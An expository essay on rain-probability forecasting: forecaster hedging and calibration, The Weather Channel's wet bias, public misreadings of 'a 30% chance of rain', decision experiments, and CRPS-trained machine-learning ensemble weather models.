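Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, describe a questionnaire sent to Weather Service offices across the country in May 1972. They wanted replies from every meteorologist there who had experience making rain probability forecasts, and from a sample of technicians who also made them. Of 1,015 questionnaires, 689 (68%) came back. The response rate ranged from 58% in the western region to 89% in the central region, but the true rates were probably higher, because some offices seem to have received more copies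 than they had forecasters. Half the copies listed the possible answers in reverse order to check whether the order affected the replies.

About half the forecasters said their impressions of how the public interpreted the probabilities affected their forecasts. Some moved toward a categorical forecast, and others toward the base rate. Both are hedging in Murphy and Epstein's sense, although the forecasters were responding to the public and not to the score. This evidence comes from the forecasters' own accounts, not from measurements of the forecasts they issued.

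The two adjustments have opposite effects on calibration. If the base rate is 20%, a forecaster who believes 70% and says 80% will look overconfident, while one who believes 70% and says 60% will look underconfident. When a verifier pools their forecasts, the errors can cancel. Suppose the first forecaster adds 10 points on likely-rain days and the second subtracts 10. The first says "80%" on days with a 70% chance of rain, and the second says it on days with a 90% chance. If both kinds of day are equally common, it will rain on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, so the office will appear perfectly calibrated at 80% even though both forecasters hedged. The public will still lose information, because "80%" will sometimes mean 70% and sometimes 90%.

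Some forecasters were also unsure what the numbers meant. The chance of rain somewhere in an area cannot be lower than the chance at any one gauge inside it. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) found that the St. Louis forecasters nevertheless put it lower on 59 of 770 occasions.

After the survey, Murphy and Winkler recommended a self-teaching manual on probability for forecasters and a free brochure for the public and the news media. They also wanted forecasters to work out more of their forecasts as probabilities first, and convert them to categorical forecasts only if the public version required it. That would at least keep the forecaster's judgment separate from decisions about presentation.

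### Feedback from verification

Sangster and Manker (1986) point out in *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program* that forecasters need results from many of their own 40% forecasts for the same period to learn whether their 40% is too high or too low. These results accumulate slowly. In the Philadelphia trial of the 1960s, the whole office issued only 49 forecasts of 40% for the 12-to-24-hour period in two years.

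In 1966 Epstein worked out how someone should combine a stated probability with a limited record of results. Wilks explains the method, which treats the stated probability as if it were worth *L* past forecasts. If a forecaster has stated probability *p* on *n* occasions and rain followed on *r* of them, the corrected probability is

(*Lp* + *r*) ÷ (*L* + *n*).

Epstein wrote that *L* = 10 best matched his confidence in the new rain forecasts before he had seen any verification. Suppose a forecaster says 90% on 20 days and it rains on 14 of them. The corrected probability is (9 + 14)/30, or 77%, which lies between the stated 90% and the observed 70%. After several hundred such forecasts, the observed frequency would almost entirely determine the corrected probability. Epstein called this correction "quality control" and intended it both for forecasters adjusting their judgment and for users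 deciding how literally to take the forecasts.

The Weather Service's regions circulated verification results. The western region published Dickey (1967), *Verification of Operational Probability of Precipitation Forecasts, April 1966-March 1967*, which covers the twelve months after the region's trial ended. The central region had a verification printout, and in 1967 Lawrence Hughes wrote a memorandum on using it to improve rain probabilities. According to Sangster and Manker, typical verification reports gave Brier scores and the observed frequency of rain for each stated probability. The reports covered both the public forecast and the guidance, a statistical forecast that was computed from a weather model and that the forecaster could accept or change.

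Sangster and Manker thought these reports left out the most useful comparison, how forecasters did when they departed from the guidance. They tested a more detailed table on 62 days of forecasts for 30 stations in the winter half-year of 1985–86, with Sangster acting as the forecaster. Sangster raised the guidance from 30% to 50% on 38 occasions. It rained on 20 of them, and the change cut the total Brier penalty from 11.42 to 9.50. Sangster also lowered the guidance from 10% to 0% on 29 occasions. It rained on six of those, and the penalty rose from 5.09 to 6.00. A forecaster can see from such a table which habit to drop, in this case rounding small chances down to zero.

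The Brier score also did not account for how much rain fell, which mattered to forecasters. The penalty for a 10% forecast on a wet day is 0.81, whether the gauge collects a hundredth of an inch or six inches. Sangster and Manker noted that a forecaster would feel much worse if the rain was a two-inch downpour. They proposed reporting the amount of rain that fell under each stated probability. In their test, 46.9 of the 89.7 inches recorded in the first forecast period fell when Sangster had forecast a 90% chance of rain, and only 0.3 inches fell when the forecast was 0%.

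It is harder to say how much feedback improved forecasts. The 1972 questionnaire included questions about it, but Murphy and Winkler, in their account of the St. Louis experiment, still listed forecasters' use of feedback as a subject that needed experimental study. The Weather Service introduced new weather models and statistical guidance in the same years, so improved scores alone would not show that the printouts had helped.

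There is even less evidence on whether Weather Service forecasters' scores affected their pay, promotion or awards. Murphy and Winkler list nine topics that their questionnaire covered, and career rewards are not among them. Sangster and Manker thought a breakdown by office could show which offices were helping or hurting the region's scores, but they doubted there would be enough forecasts for a breakdown by individual forecaster. Too few forecasts would also have made individual scores a poor basis for deciding whom to promote.

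### Calibration at the Weather Service

Despite the hedging that forecasters reported, the Weather Service's published probabilities were well calibrated overall. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from regular forecasts and experiments that forecasters could produce reliable probabilities for both. Wilks describes the Service's calibration over many years as excellent, citing Murphy's 1985 analysis of a half-year of rain forecasts from across the country in 1980. Wilks calculates that the sample of about 12,000 leaves an uncertainty of around 2.5 percentage points in the true frequency behind a stated probability.

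The guidance was also fairly reliable by the 1980s, which gave forecasters a good starting point. In Sangster and Manker's sample, rain followed 11.5% of the 565 guidance forecasts that gave a 10% chance of rain, and 36% of the 273 that gave a 30% chance.

The forecasts were informative as well as calibrated. Those in Murphy and Winkler's 1977 sample had an average skill score of about 0.31 across all lead times. In a sample they published in 1992, the scores for three successive lead times were 0.57, 0.38 and 0.30 in the cool half of the year, and 0.37, 0.24 and 0.21 in the warm half, when scattered showers are harder to predict.

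One forecaster's exaggeration could offset another's caution in these national figures, but the figures do limit how far the Service's forecasts could have been too high or too low overall.

### The Weather Channel

The Weather Channel is a commercial broadcaster whose cable network reached more than 87 million American households in the mid-2000s. For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) recorded the rain probabilities on the channel's website every day from November 2004 to January 2006. They compared 169,163 forecasts for 42 locations with hourly rain records. Each forecast covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on the same day or a day up to nine days ahead.

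The Channel's same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, but its low ones greatly overstated the chance of rain. It gave a 20% chance for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of the time. Meteorologists call this tendency a wet bias. The bias was worse from April to September, when same-day forecasts averaged 26% and it rained 18% of the time. In the colder months, they averaged 21% and it rained 18% of the time.

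The table shows how the forecasts changed with lead time.

| Days ahead | Average forecast | Rain observed | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.2% | 18.0% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 24.2% | 21.1% | 0.16 |
| 6 | 23.1% | 21.2% | 0.05 |
| 7 | 19.8% | 21.2% | 0.00 |
| 8 | 26.5% | 21.3% | −0.12 |
| 9 | 23.0% | 20.9% | −0.08 |

Someone who forecast the base rate of rain every day would have scored better than The Weather Channel did eight and nine days ahead. The Channel's most common eight-day forecast was 60%, which it issued 4,082 times out of 16,815, while it issued 50% only 95 times. Nine days ahead, the observed frequency of rain was between 12% and 32% whatever probability the Channel gave, so when it forecast 0% or 60% it claimed far more knowledge than it had.

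The Brier score did little to discourage the wet bias. The Channel's same-day "20%" forecasts were almost four times too high, and it issued them on more than a quarter of all days. Replacing every one with 5.5% would have improved its same-day score by only about 0.006, from 0.095 to 0.089.

Bickel and Kim, who had help from Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at the Channel, suggest that its editing software caused some of the bias. When forecasters changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", the software made the smallest adjustment to the underlying probabilities that would fit the new description. It counted any chance of precipitation up to 29% as dry, and seems to have treated all chances in that range as nearly equivalent. Editing cannot explain the errors in the longest-range forecasts, because people rarely edited anything more than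 six days ahead. Those errors came mainly from the automatic forecasts.

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that the Channel deliberately issued few 50% forecasts because it believed users would take 50% to mean that the forecaster didn't know. But it rains on only about 22% of days in the paper's data, so a 50% forecast tells users that rain is more than twice as likely as usual. Like the Weather Service forecasters in 1972, the Channel was changing its probabilities because of how it expected people to read them. But the Channel did this as a policy, so the effects all ran in the same direction instead of varying from one forecaster to another.

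The later study also allows a comparison with the Weather Service. It covers almost 13 million forecasts, including some from a third provider, at 734 stations from November 2008 to October 2010. These are the results for one day ahead:

| | Average forecast | Rain observed | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Service, October–March | 20.1% | 21.8% | 0.47 |
| Weather Channel, October–March | 24.8% | 21.6% | 0.42 |
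| Weather Service, April–September | 18.9% | 22.0% | 0.36 |
| Weather Channel, April–September | 22.5% | 21.8% | 0.33 |

The Channel's wet bias at this range had almost disappeared in the warm months, but not in the cold ones. The Weather Service understated the chance of precipitation, and most of its stated probabilities were not well calibrated by the strict test that such a large sample allows. Part of the error came from how the Service's website displayed forecasts. It did not show 0% and usually did not show 10%, so Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%. Forecasts in the middle of the range were also about 5 points too low, as if "40%" stood for everything from 40% to 50%.

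The Weather Service still had the better skill scores. It had an advantage in the western states because its forecasts there had a shorter lead time than the Channel's, but it also did better in the Northeast, where the lead times and forecast periods were identical. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the Channel was not adding skill beyond what the public could already get from the Weather Service, although the Channel's 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. forecast period probably suited many people in the West better.

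The evidence on local television is more limited. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) evaluates about a year of forecasts from the Weather Service and the main media outlets in Oklahoma City and finds no clear best source. The journalist Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when Kansas City television forecasters gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time. Two cities are too few to establish how common a wet bias is among local stations.

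### Unexpected rain and unexpected sun

The usual explanation for the wet bias, that viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sun, does not fit all the data. Silver writes that people blame the forecaster for unexpected rain but treat an unexpected dry day as a bonus, and that Rose acknowledged the Channel would probably be in trouble if its rain forecasts were unbiased. This suggests that the bias was not purely a software accident. But a forecaster who mainly wanted to avoid surprising people with rain would rarely say 0%, and the Channel said it 4,316 times in its same-day forecasts alone.

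Viewers may well have good reason to mind unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella for nothing, but in the cost-loss model, each user already allows for this by choosing how high the chance of rain must be before they act. A person for whom protection costs $1 and a soaking costs $10 should act on any chance above 10%. On the days when the Channel said 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time, so this person would have spent $1 to avoid an average loss of 55 cents. Anyone with a threshold between 5.5% and 20% would have made the same mistake. People with lower or higher thresholds would have acted as they would have on an honest forecast, so nobody who used the number in this way gained from the exaggeration.

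The argument is stronger for forecasts that give no probability. A forecaster choosing between a sun symbol and a rain symbol must set a threshold for the audience, and if most people hate getting wet, it makes sense to show rain when the chance is well below 50%. Wilks notes that in 1950 Irving Gringorten used a model equivalent to the cost-loss model to argue for separating the roles of forecaster and decision maker, which probability forecasts make possible. A forecaster who raises the probability out of caution combines the roles again, and users cannot tell how much was added.

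The best case for a wet bias is that some viewers ignore low probabilities they ought to act on. Someone who should take an umbrella at 5% but never reacts to anything under 15% would be better off hearing 20%. But 20% would mislead viewers who take it literally, and those who notice the exaggeration will learn to discount the forecasts. A broadcaster could help viewers who ignore low probabilities by reporting the honest 5% and recommending an umbrella to anyone who needs to stay dry.

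## What the public understands by a chance of rain

In the 1960s, many Weather Bureau forecasters doubted that the public would understand rain probabilities, and The Weather Channel later avoided forecasts of 50% for a similar reason. Researchers have since tested whether people know what the percentage means and whether having it makes their decisions better or worse.

### The percentage and the event

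By the late 1970s, critics who wanted probabilities removed from public forecasts could cite several surveys in which most people misinterpreted "a 30% chance of rain". Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, replied that nobody had checked whether people misunderstood forecasts given in words just as often. They added that nobody had separated confusion about the percentage from confusion about the event it described.

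Seventy-nine people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly students who had answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper, filled out a questionnaire about rain forecasts in May 1979. Only 39% chose the official meaning of a 30% forecast, which is a 30% chance of rain at any one point in the forecast area, such as one's own house. Another 56% thought it meant a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area. But they had as much trouble with "precipitation is likely today", for which only 28% chose the point meaning. The difference was not statistically significant, so numbers may not have reduced the confusion, but nothing suggested that they had caused it.

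The respondents did much better on the percentage itself. When asked what an 80% forecast meant, 90% chose the right answer. Half of them had an easy version, in which the right answer was "an 80% chance of precipitation", but 87% of the others correctly chose "a 20% chance of no precipitation". On a harder question about a 20% forecast, 65% correctly chose odds of 8 to 2 against rain. Most of the others thought it would rain on exactly two of ten such occasions, which is wrong only because of the word "exactly". Murphy and colleagues concluded that removing the percentages would not clear up the confusion, because people were mainly unsure what event the forecast referred to.

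Confusing rain at one point with rain somewhere in the area can still mislead people. Suppose a forecaster expects showers to wet 30% of a city and issues a 30% forecast. A resident might read this as a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the city. If they also expect any showers to cover a third of the city, they would put the chance of rain at their home at only 10%.

### Five cities

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, argued that the confusion was over what the percentage is a percentage of, which they called its reference class. For meteorologists, it is days. When conditions are like today's, it rains the next day three times in ten. A listener may instead think it will rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region. Either reading implies that it will certainly rain tomorrow and that only the time or place is in doubt.

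In the fall of 2002, researchers surveyed 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. They asked which of three statements best explained a 30% chance of rain tomorrow: that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the last explanation, days. In the European cities, only a fifth to a third did, and the most popular answer was time. Europeans also picked days most often as the worst explanation, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd."

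Longer experience with probability forecasts did little to help people understand them. The forecasts had appeared in New York's mass media since 1965, in Amsterdam's since 1975 and in Berlin's since the late 1980s, while people in Milan could find them only online and the Athens media did not report them at all. Yet people in Amsterdam and Berlin did not do clearly better than people in Milan and Athens. Among individuals, the share of life spent with such forecasts correlated at only 0.2 with choosing the "days" answer, accounting for about 4% of the variation in answers.

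One reason may be that few forecasts came with an explanation, and some explanations were wrong. The Dutch weather institute's website explained a 10–30% chance as rain "almost nowhere" and a 30–70% chance as rain "in some places", which taught readers the region interpretation. A scientist there told Gigerenzer and colleagues that when the institute asked people, including meteorologists, what the percentages meant, it heard all three interpretations.

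### How far the surveys can be trusted

The two questionnaires listed different wrong answers, so they revealed different errors. Over half of the Eugene respondents chose "somewhere in the area", which was not an option on the five-city questionnaire. Only about 3% chose the time reading that was popular in Europe.

For *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts*, Morss, Demuth and Lazo (2008) surveyed about 1,500 people in the US and asked them twice what a rain probability means, with slightly different answers to choose from each time. The days interpretation was chosen by 29% of respondents in one version and 19% in the other, but only 7% chose it both times. If the two answers had been unrelated, 5% to 6% would have chosen it both times by chance. Many people therefore seem to have picked whichever sentence sounded best rather than reported a settled belief.

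Juanchich and Sirota (2018), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, tested whether the "days like tomorrow" answer was badly worded. The 92 Americans who rated five explanations of a 30% forecast found that one the hardest to understand and imagine. Juanchich and Sirota then offered 114 other people a new correct answer, that rain would fall "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". Of those who chose a listed interpretation, 67% chose the correct one, compared with 53% in an earlier study of similar people that used the "days" wording.

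The new wording may have removed one misunderstanding but hidden another. In a pilot study, 29% of participants took the forecast to mean that three in ten forecasters expected rain. The main study did not offer that misreading as an answer, so people who held it could have chosen the "correct" one. A second question avoided this problem by asking whether rain was certain. 73% understood that it might not rain at all, while about a quarter thought it would certainly rain somewhere or for some of the time. On this evidence, most Americans grasp the main point of a rain probability even if they cannot pick out its definition, but a substantial minority do not.

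### When a misreading matters

Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's walk to the store and back. The average answer was 56% for people who chose the days interpretation, 54% for those who chose time and 51% for region. People who thought rain was certain would take an umbrella at a slightly lower chance of rain.

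For a short errand, all three interpretations of a 30% chance of rain lead to much the same decision. If it will rain for 30% of the day at an unknown time, the chance that it is raining at any given moment is 30%. If it will rain in 30% of the region at an unknown place, the chance of rain at any given spot is also 30%. The decisions differ when someone needs the whole day to stay dry. Juanchich and Sirota give the example of a farmer who takes a 20% chance to mean that it will definitely rain for part of the day, and needlessly postpones the harvest.

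### Decisions with and without probabilities

A better way to test whether probabilities are useful is to give them to some people and not others. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports an experiment of this kind, in which University of Washington students managed a town's winter roads in a computer game. On each of 120 simulated nights, a player could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. By the cost-loss rule, players should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%.

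All players saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, based on real forecasts for two cities in Washington State. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The fourth group got advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% rule, but no probability. For half the nights, the researchers doubled the typical error in the temperature forecasts.

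To remove the effect of luck, they scored each decision by its expected cost, which was $1,000 for salting and $6,000 times the chance of freezing for not salting. The table shows how much more each group spent per night than it would have with the best possible strategy, and its average trust in the forecasts on a scale from 1 to 5. It covers the 150 players who started with the more accurate forecasts.

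| Information besides the temperature | Extra cost, normal errors | Extra cost, doubled errors | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Players given probabilities made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more, and larger errors did less damage to their decisions. The percentage and the frequency worked about equally well, which is some evidence that people don't need to hear about "days like this" to use a probability. But the benefit disappeared among the 134 players who began with the less accurate forecasts. They also trusted the later, more accurate forecasts less than other players did.

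But percentages made players less likely to salt when the chance of freezing was low but high enough to justify salting. On nights with a 17–23% chance, players who saw the percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. Players who described using a percentage cut-off put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the best threshold. They seem to have understood that 20% was a small chance without working out that a $6,000 penalty made it worth guarding against. The advice group did not do significantly better than players with no advice. Joslyn and LeClerc gave other players both advice and a probability. These players made better decisions overall than those who saw only the temperature, but they still often failed to salt at low probabilities.

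The players were students risking small cash prizes, but other experiments have given similar results. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for the Met office, Britain's weather service, describes a test in which students used a temperature forecast to choose the most likely of several outcomes. Those who saw the forecast's uncertainty chose correctly 85.2% of the time, compared with 68.5% for those who saw a single temperature. The improvement was about the same for students of business, science and the humanities.

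The Met Office also helped develop an online game in which more than 8,000 people ran an ice cream business using weather forecasts. Players who saw a probability of rain did better on average than those who did not. The difference was especially large compared with players who saw only a weather symbol, who tended to overestimate the chance of rain. The players chose to take part, so they may have been more interested in weather than most people, but they were a much broader group than the students.

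People allow for some error in a forecast even when it leaves out the uncertainty. In the road-salting game, the most common cut-off among players who reported using temperature was 34°F, two degrees above freezing, which suggests that they were allowing for errors. But people can badly misjudge how large the errors might be. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) gives the example of Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 1997. The Weather Service had issued two figures for the expected height of a spring flood, and residents generally did not realize that the river could rise much higher. It rose several feet above the forecast, an error within the normal range, and caused major damage. A probability forecast might have led the city to build higher defenses, but nobody can know.

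### Trust after false alarms

Forecasters also worry that people will stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn tested this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), using another version of the salting game. The penalty was now $5,000, so players should have salted when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. They varied the probability at which a computer advised salting. Lowering this threshold produced more false alarms but left fewer freezing nights without a warning. Some players saw only the temperature and the advice, while others also saw the probability of freezing.

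This table shows the results for 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Advice to salt from | False alarms | Freezes without advice to salt | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

More false alarms reduced trust, but the effect was modest. Among players who saw no probability, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly improve trust, decisions or compliance with the advice. Showing the probability and keeping the threshold at 20% worked better. The expected cost of players' decisions fell from $1,050 to $991 a night, and they followed the advice more closely. Their trust also rose, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. A probability may make a false alarm easier to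 forgive, because a player who salts at a 25% chance of freezing knows the temperature will probably stay above freezing.

It is less clear how far this applies to dangerous weather, where a false alarm can mean leaving home for nothing. Baker's 1991 analysis of hurricane evacuations suggested that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again. For tornadoes and flash floods, the National Research Council warned that adding a statement of uncertainty to a short, clear instruction could delay people who need to act at once. But it noted that people who remember false alarms already guess whether a warning is right, so some consistent information about confidence might help them.

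A single warning threshold cannot suit everyone who receives the warning, as the cost-loss model implies. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey in which German emergency managers said when they would begin preparing for a hypothetical storm. About 30% would start at a 50% chance, and about 35% would wait for 70%.

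### How presentation changes understanding

How a forecast is presented affects what people think it means and how well they use it. In 2009, the psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues found that people made fewer errors about the reference class when a forecast also gave the chance of no rain. The wording "30% chance of rain, 70% chance of no rain" makes it harder to believe that rain is certain and only its timing is in doubt. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommended a more direct remedy, a sentence explaining that the percentage does not refer to how long, where or how much it will rain.

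*Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger et al., 2022) reviewed research on how probabilities affect people's decisions to protect themselves. It concluded that average people can understand and use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that probabilities then generally improve decisions. According to Mylne, the review found 327 relevant studies but cited only 15 for the finding that people decide better, trust forecasts more or understand them better with probabilities than with categorical statements. The evidence did not clearly favor percentages over frequencies, but it did favor putting a number beside any verbal description of a chance. Players in the ice cream game also did better with a figure such as 40% than with "high", "medium" or "low".

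Presentation can also change how good people think a forecast is. Respondents to the Eugene questionnaire graded forecasts for a day when it had rained by noon, and they gave better grades to higher stated probabilities of rain. That is reasonable for one rainy day, since the Brier score would rank the forecasts in the same order. But Ripberger and colleagues report that people tend to see forecasts with higher stated probabilities as more accurate even before they know the outcome. A forecaster can therefore seem more accurate by announcing a 70% chance of dry weather instead of a 30% chance of rain, although the two forecasts are identical and will get the same Brier score.

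## Ensemble forecasts and machine-learning weather models

In the 1960s, Weather Bureau forecasters used their judgment to put a probability on rain, sometimes starting from a statistical estimate. Weather centers now usually begin by running a computer model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in 15 of 50 runs, their first estimate of the chance of rain is 30%. Meteorologists call the set of runs an ensemble and each run a member.

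### From Epstein's recipe to operational forecasts

Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, and on some days a small error in the starting conditions ruins a forecast within a few days. Forecasters can't tell from a single model run whether today is one of those days. In 1969 Edward Epstein described a way to find out, in a passage Wilks quotes. The method was to draw starting points at random, with likelier states of the atmosphere drawn more often, run the model forward from each, and calculate averages and variances from the results. Epstein used these runs only to check another method, in which equations predicted the average and variance directly. Wilks, rereading the paper decades later, was surprised to find that Epstein had apparently invented ensemble forecasting.

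Palmer's *The primacy of doubt* (2017) traces the operational use of ensembles to monthly forecasts, for which a single model run was useless. Around 1992, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US National Meteorological Center began running ensembles for forecasts up to about ten days ahead, which meteorologists had previously made with single runs.

The models are imperfect too. They can't simulate every cloud, so they estimate the combined effect of small clouds from the conditions around them. ECMWF began adding random variation to such estimates, which made the ensemble members differ more. Palmer, who worked there for many years, recalls no other change to the model that raised forecast scores as much.

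An ensemble gives users the probability that the cost-loss rule requires. Palmer compared ECMWF's ensemble with its more detailed single forecast, using six-day forecasts of whether more than a millimeter of rain would fall over Europe and North Africa in the winter of 2016–17. The ensemble was more valuable across a range of cost-loss ratios.

Even so, Palmer thought weather centers had not fully accepted probabilities. Forecasters could give too much weight to the detailed single run, and the media pressed them to sound certain. In March 2017 the US Weather Service predicted 12 to 18 inches of snow for New York City, and about 7 inches fell. Palmer wanted centers to drop the separate single forecast and to compare themselves using scores for whole ensembles instead of mainly by that forecast's errors.

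### The continuous ranked probability score

The Brier score works for events that either happen or don't. A temperature can take any value, so weather centers use an extension called the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It takes every possible threshold, calculates the Brier score for the event "the temperature is at or below this threshold", and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − *H*(*z*))² d*z*.

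Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at or below *z*, and *H*(*z*) is 1 if the observed temperature was at or below *z* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that four members predict 1, 3, 4 and 8°C, and the temperature turns out to be 7°C.

| Thresholds | Forecast chance of being at or below | Did it happen? | Brier score | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
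| 1 to 3°C | 25% | No | 0.0625 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 3 to 4°C | 50% | No | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 7°C | 75% | No | 0.5625 | 3 | 1.6875 |
| 7 to 8°C | 75% | Yes | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 |

At thresholds below 1°C and above 8°C, all the members were right, so those thresholds add nothing. The CRPS is the sum of the last column, 2.125°C.

The CRPS also equals the average distance between the members and the observation, minus half the average distance between members, where the second average covers every ordered pair, including each member paired with itself. In this case that is 3.5 − 1.375 = 2.125. The first term penalizes members for being far from the observation, and the second gives credit for spread. The CRPS is strictly proper, so forecasters cannot gain by adding needless spread, which raises the first term by more than the second.

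For a forecast of a single temperature, the CRPS is the size of the error. A forecast of 4°C, the average of the four members, would have scored 3, worse than the ensemble. But if the temperature had been 5°C, the single forecast would have scored better, 1 against the ensemble's 1.125. As with rain probabilities, one occasion is little evidence of which forecaster is better.

### Checking for overconfidence

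Verifiers compare an ensemble's spread with its error to find out whether it is too narrow or too wide. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard test, which is that over many forecasts, the standard deviation of the members should match the typical error of their average (both calculated as root mean squares). If the spread is 1.5°C and the error is 2°C, the ratio is 0.75 and the ensemble is too narrow, or overconfident. A ratio above 1 means the ensemble is too wide.

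Another check is to rank the observation among the members. If 50 members and the observation all behave like draws from the same distribution, the observation is equally likely to land in any of 51 positions: below all the members, between any two neighbors, or above them all. It should fall outside the ensemble about 4% of the time. If it falls outside on 15% of days, the members are too close together.

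An ensemble can pass these tests without being informative. A forecaster who drew 50 temperatures at random from past years would pass both, just as someone who always states the base rate is calibrated. Centers therefore also look at the CRPS.

An ensemble that was once too narrow can become too wide if its errors shrink and its spread does not. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that ECMWF's technical advisers noted this change from too narrow to too wide in its physics-based forecasts of tropical cyclone positions in October 2025. The three-day position error had meanwhile fallen to its lowest level so far.

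### How squared error blurs a forecast

Machine-learning weather models are neural networks that developers train on decades of past weather. Training repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce a penalty that the developers choose. For the first generation of these models, the penalty was the average squared error of a single forecast.

To see what that choice does, suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two towns and none on the other, and nobody can tell which. The table gives the expected penalty summed over both towns. The ensemble's squared error is calculated from the average of its members' forecasts.

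| Forecast | Squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in the first town, none in the second | 100 | 10 |
| 5 mm in both towns | 50 | 10 |
| Half the members put the storm over each town | 50 | 5 |

If a storm is equally likely to drop 10 mm of rain on either of two towns and will miss the other, squared error favors forecasting 5 mm in both, even though that cannot happen. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong town is penalized twice, once for the rain it predicted there and once for the rain it missed in the other town. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model to blur storms, especially at longer ranges, where their positions are less certain. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead favors an ensemble of forecasts with sharp storms in different places.

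Lang and colleagues found this difference in ECMWF's models. The version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) trained on squared error lost fine detail between the first and tenth days of a wind forecast, while members from the version trained on a form of the CRPS kept realistic detail throughout. The comparison is fairly clean because the two versions have largely the same architecture, although the second also receives random noise so that its members differ. Running several squared-error models together does not solve the problem, since such ensembles tend to have too little spread.

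To train the CRPS version, the developers start two or four copies of the model from the same past weather, give each copy different noise, and score the resulting ensemble against the weather that followed. The first stage uses six-hour forecasts, and later stages extend them to three days. Identical forecasts would get no credit for spread, so training pushes the copies apart wherever the weather is uncertain.

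With only two members, the ordinary CRPS formula gives half the credit for spread that a very large ensemble would get, so training on it would produce forecasts that are too narrow. The fair CRPS fixes this by leaving each member's zero distance from itself out of the average distance between members. But it can give a perfect score of 0 to a bad forecast. If one member predicts exactly the observed 7°C and the other predicts 27°C, the fair score is 10 − 10 = 0, and it would stay 0 however wrong the second member was. The low-precision arithmetic that developers use to save computing time makes such exact matches more likely. To prevent this problem, Lang and colleagues mixed 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one, which gives this pair a score of 0.25.

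### Results at ECMWF and Google DeepMind

ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble, AIFS ENS, went into operation on 1 July 2025 with 51 members, alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF 2025). Haiden and Chevallier report that its errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based ensemble for most quantities in the medium range. For rain, the improvement amounts to half a day to a day of extra notice. The AI forecasts predict the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimate their strength.

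Training on a proper score did not guarantee good calibration. Lang and colleagues tested forecasts from February to September 2024 and found that the AI ensemble's spread was too wide outside the tropics for several quantities. For one standard measure of air pressure patterns, its spread matched its error less well than the physics ensemble's did. The researchers suspected that the starting conditions were the cause. ECMWF exaggerates the differences between these conditions to make its physics ensemble more reliable, but the AI model probably did not need this because its errors were smaller.

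Google DeepMind has produced realistic ensembles in two ways. Its GenCast model was the first AI system to clearly outperform ECMWF's physics ensemble. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a forecast. A model can therefore avoid blurring without being trained on a proper score. DeepMind trained GenCast's successor, FGN, directly on the fair CRPS, using two ensemble members at a time. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) tested both models on weather from 2023. FGN had the better CRPS on 99.9% of the combinations of quantity, height and lead time, by an average of 6.5%. The ratio of its spread to its error stayed close to 1.

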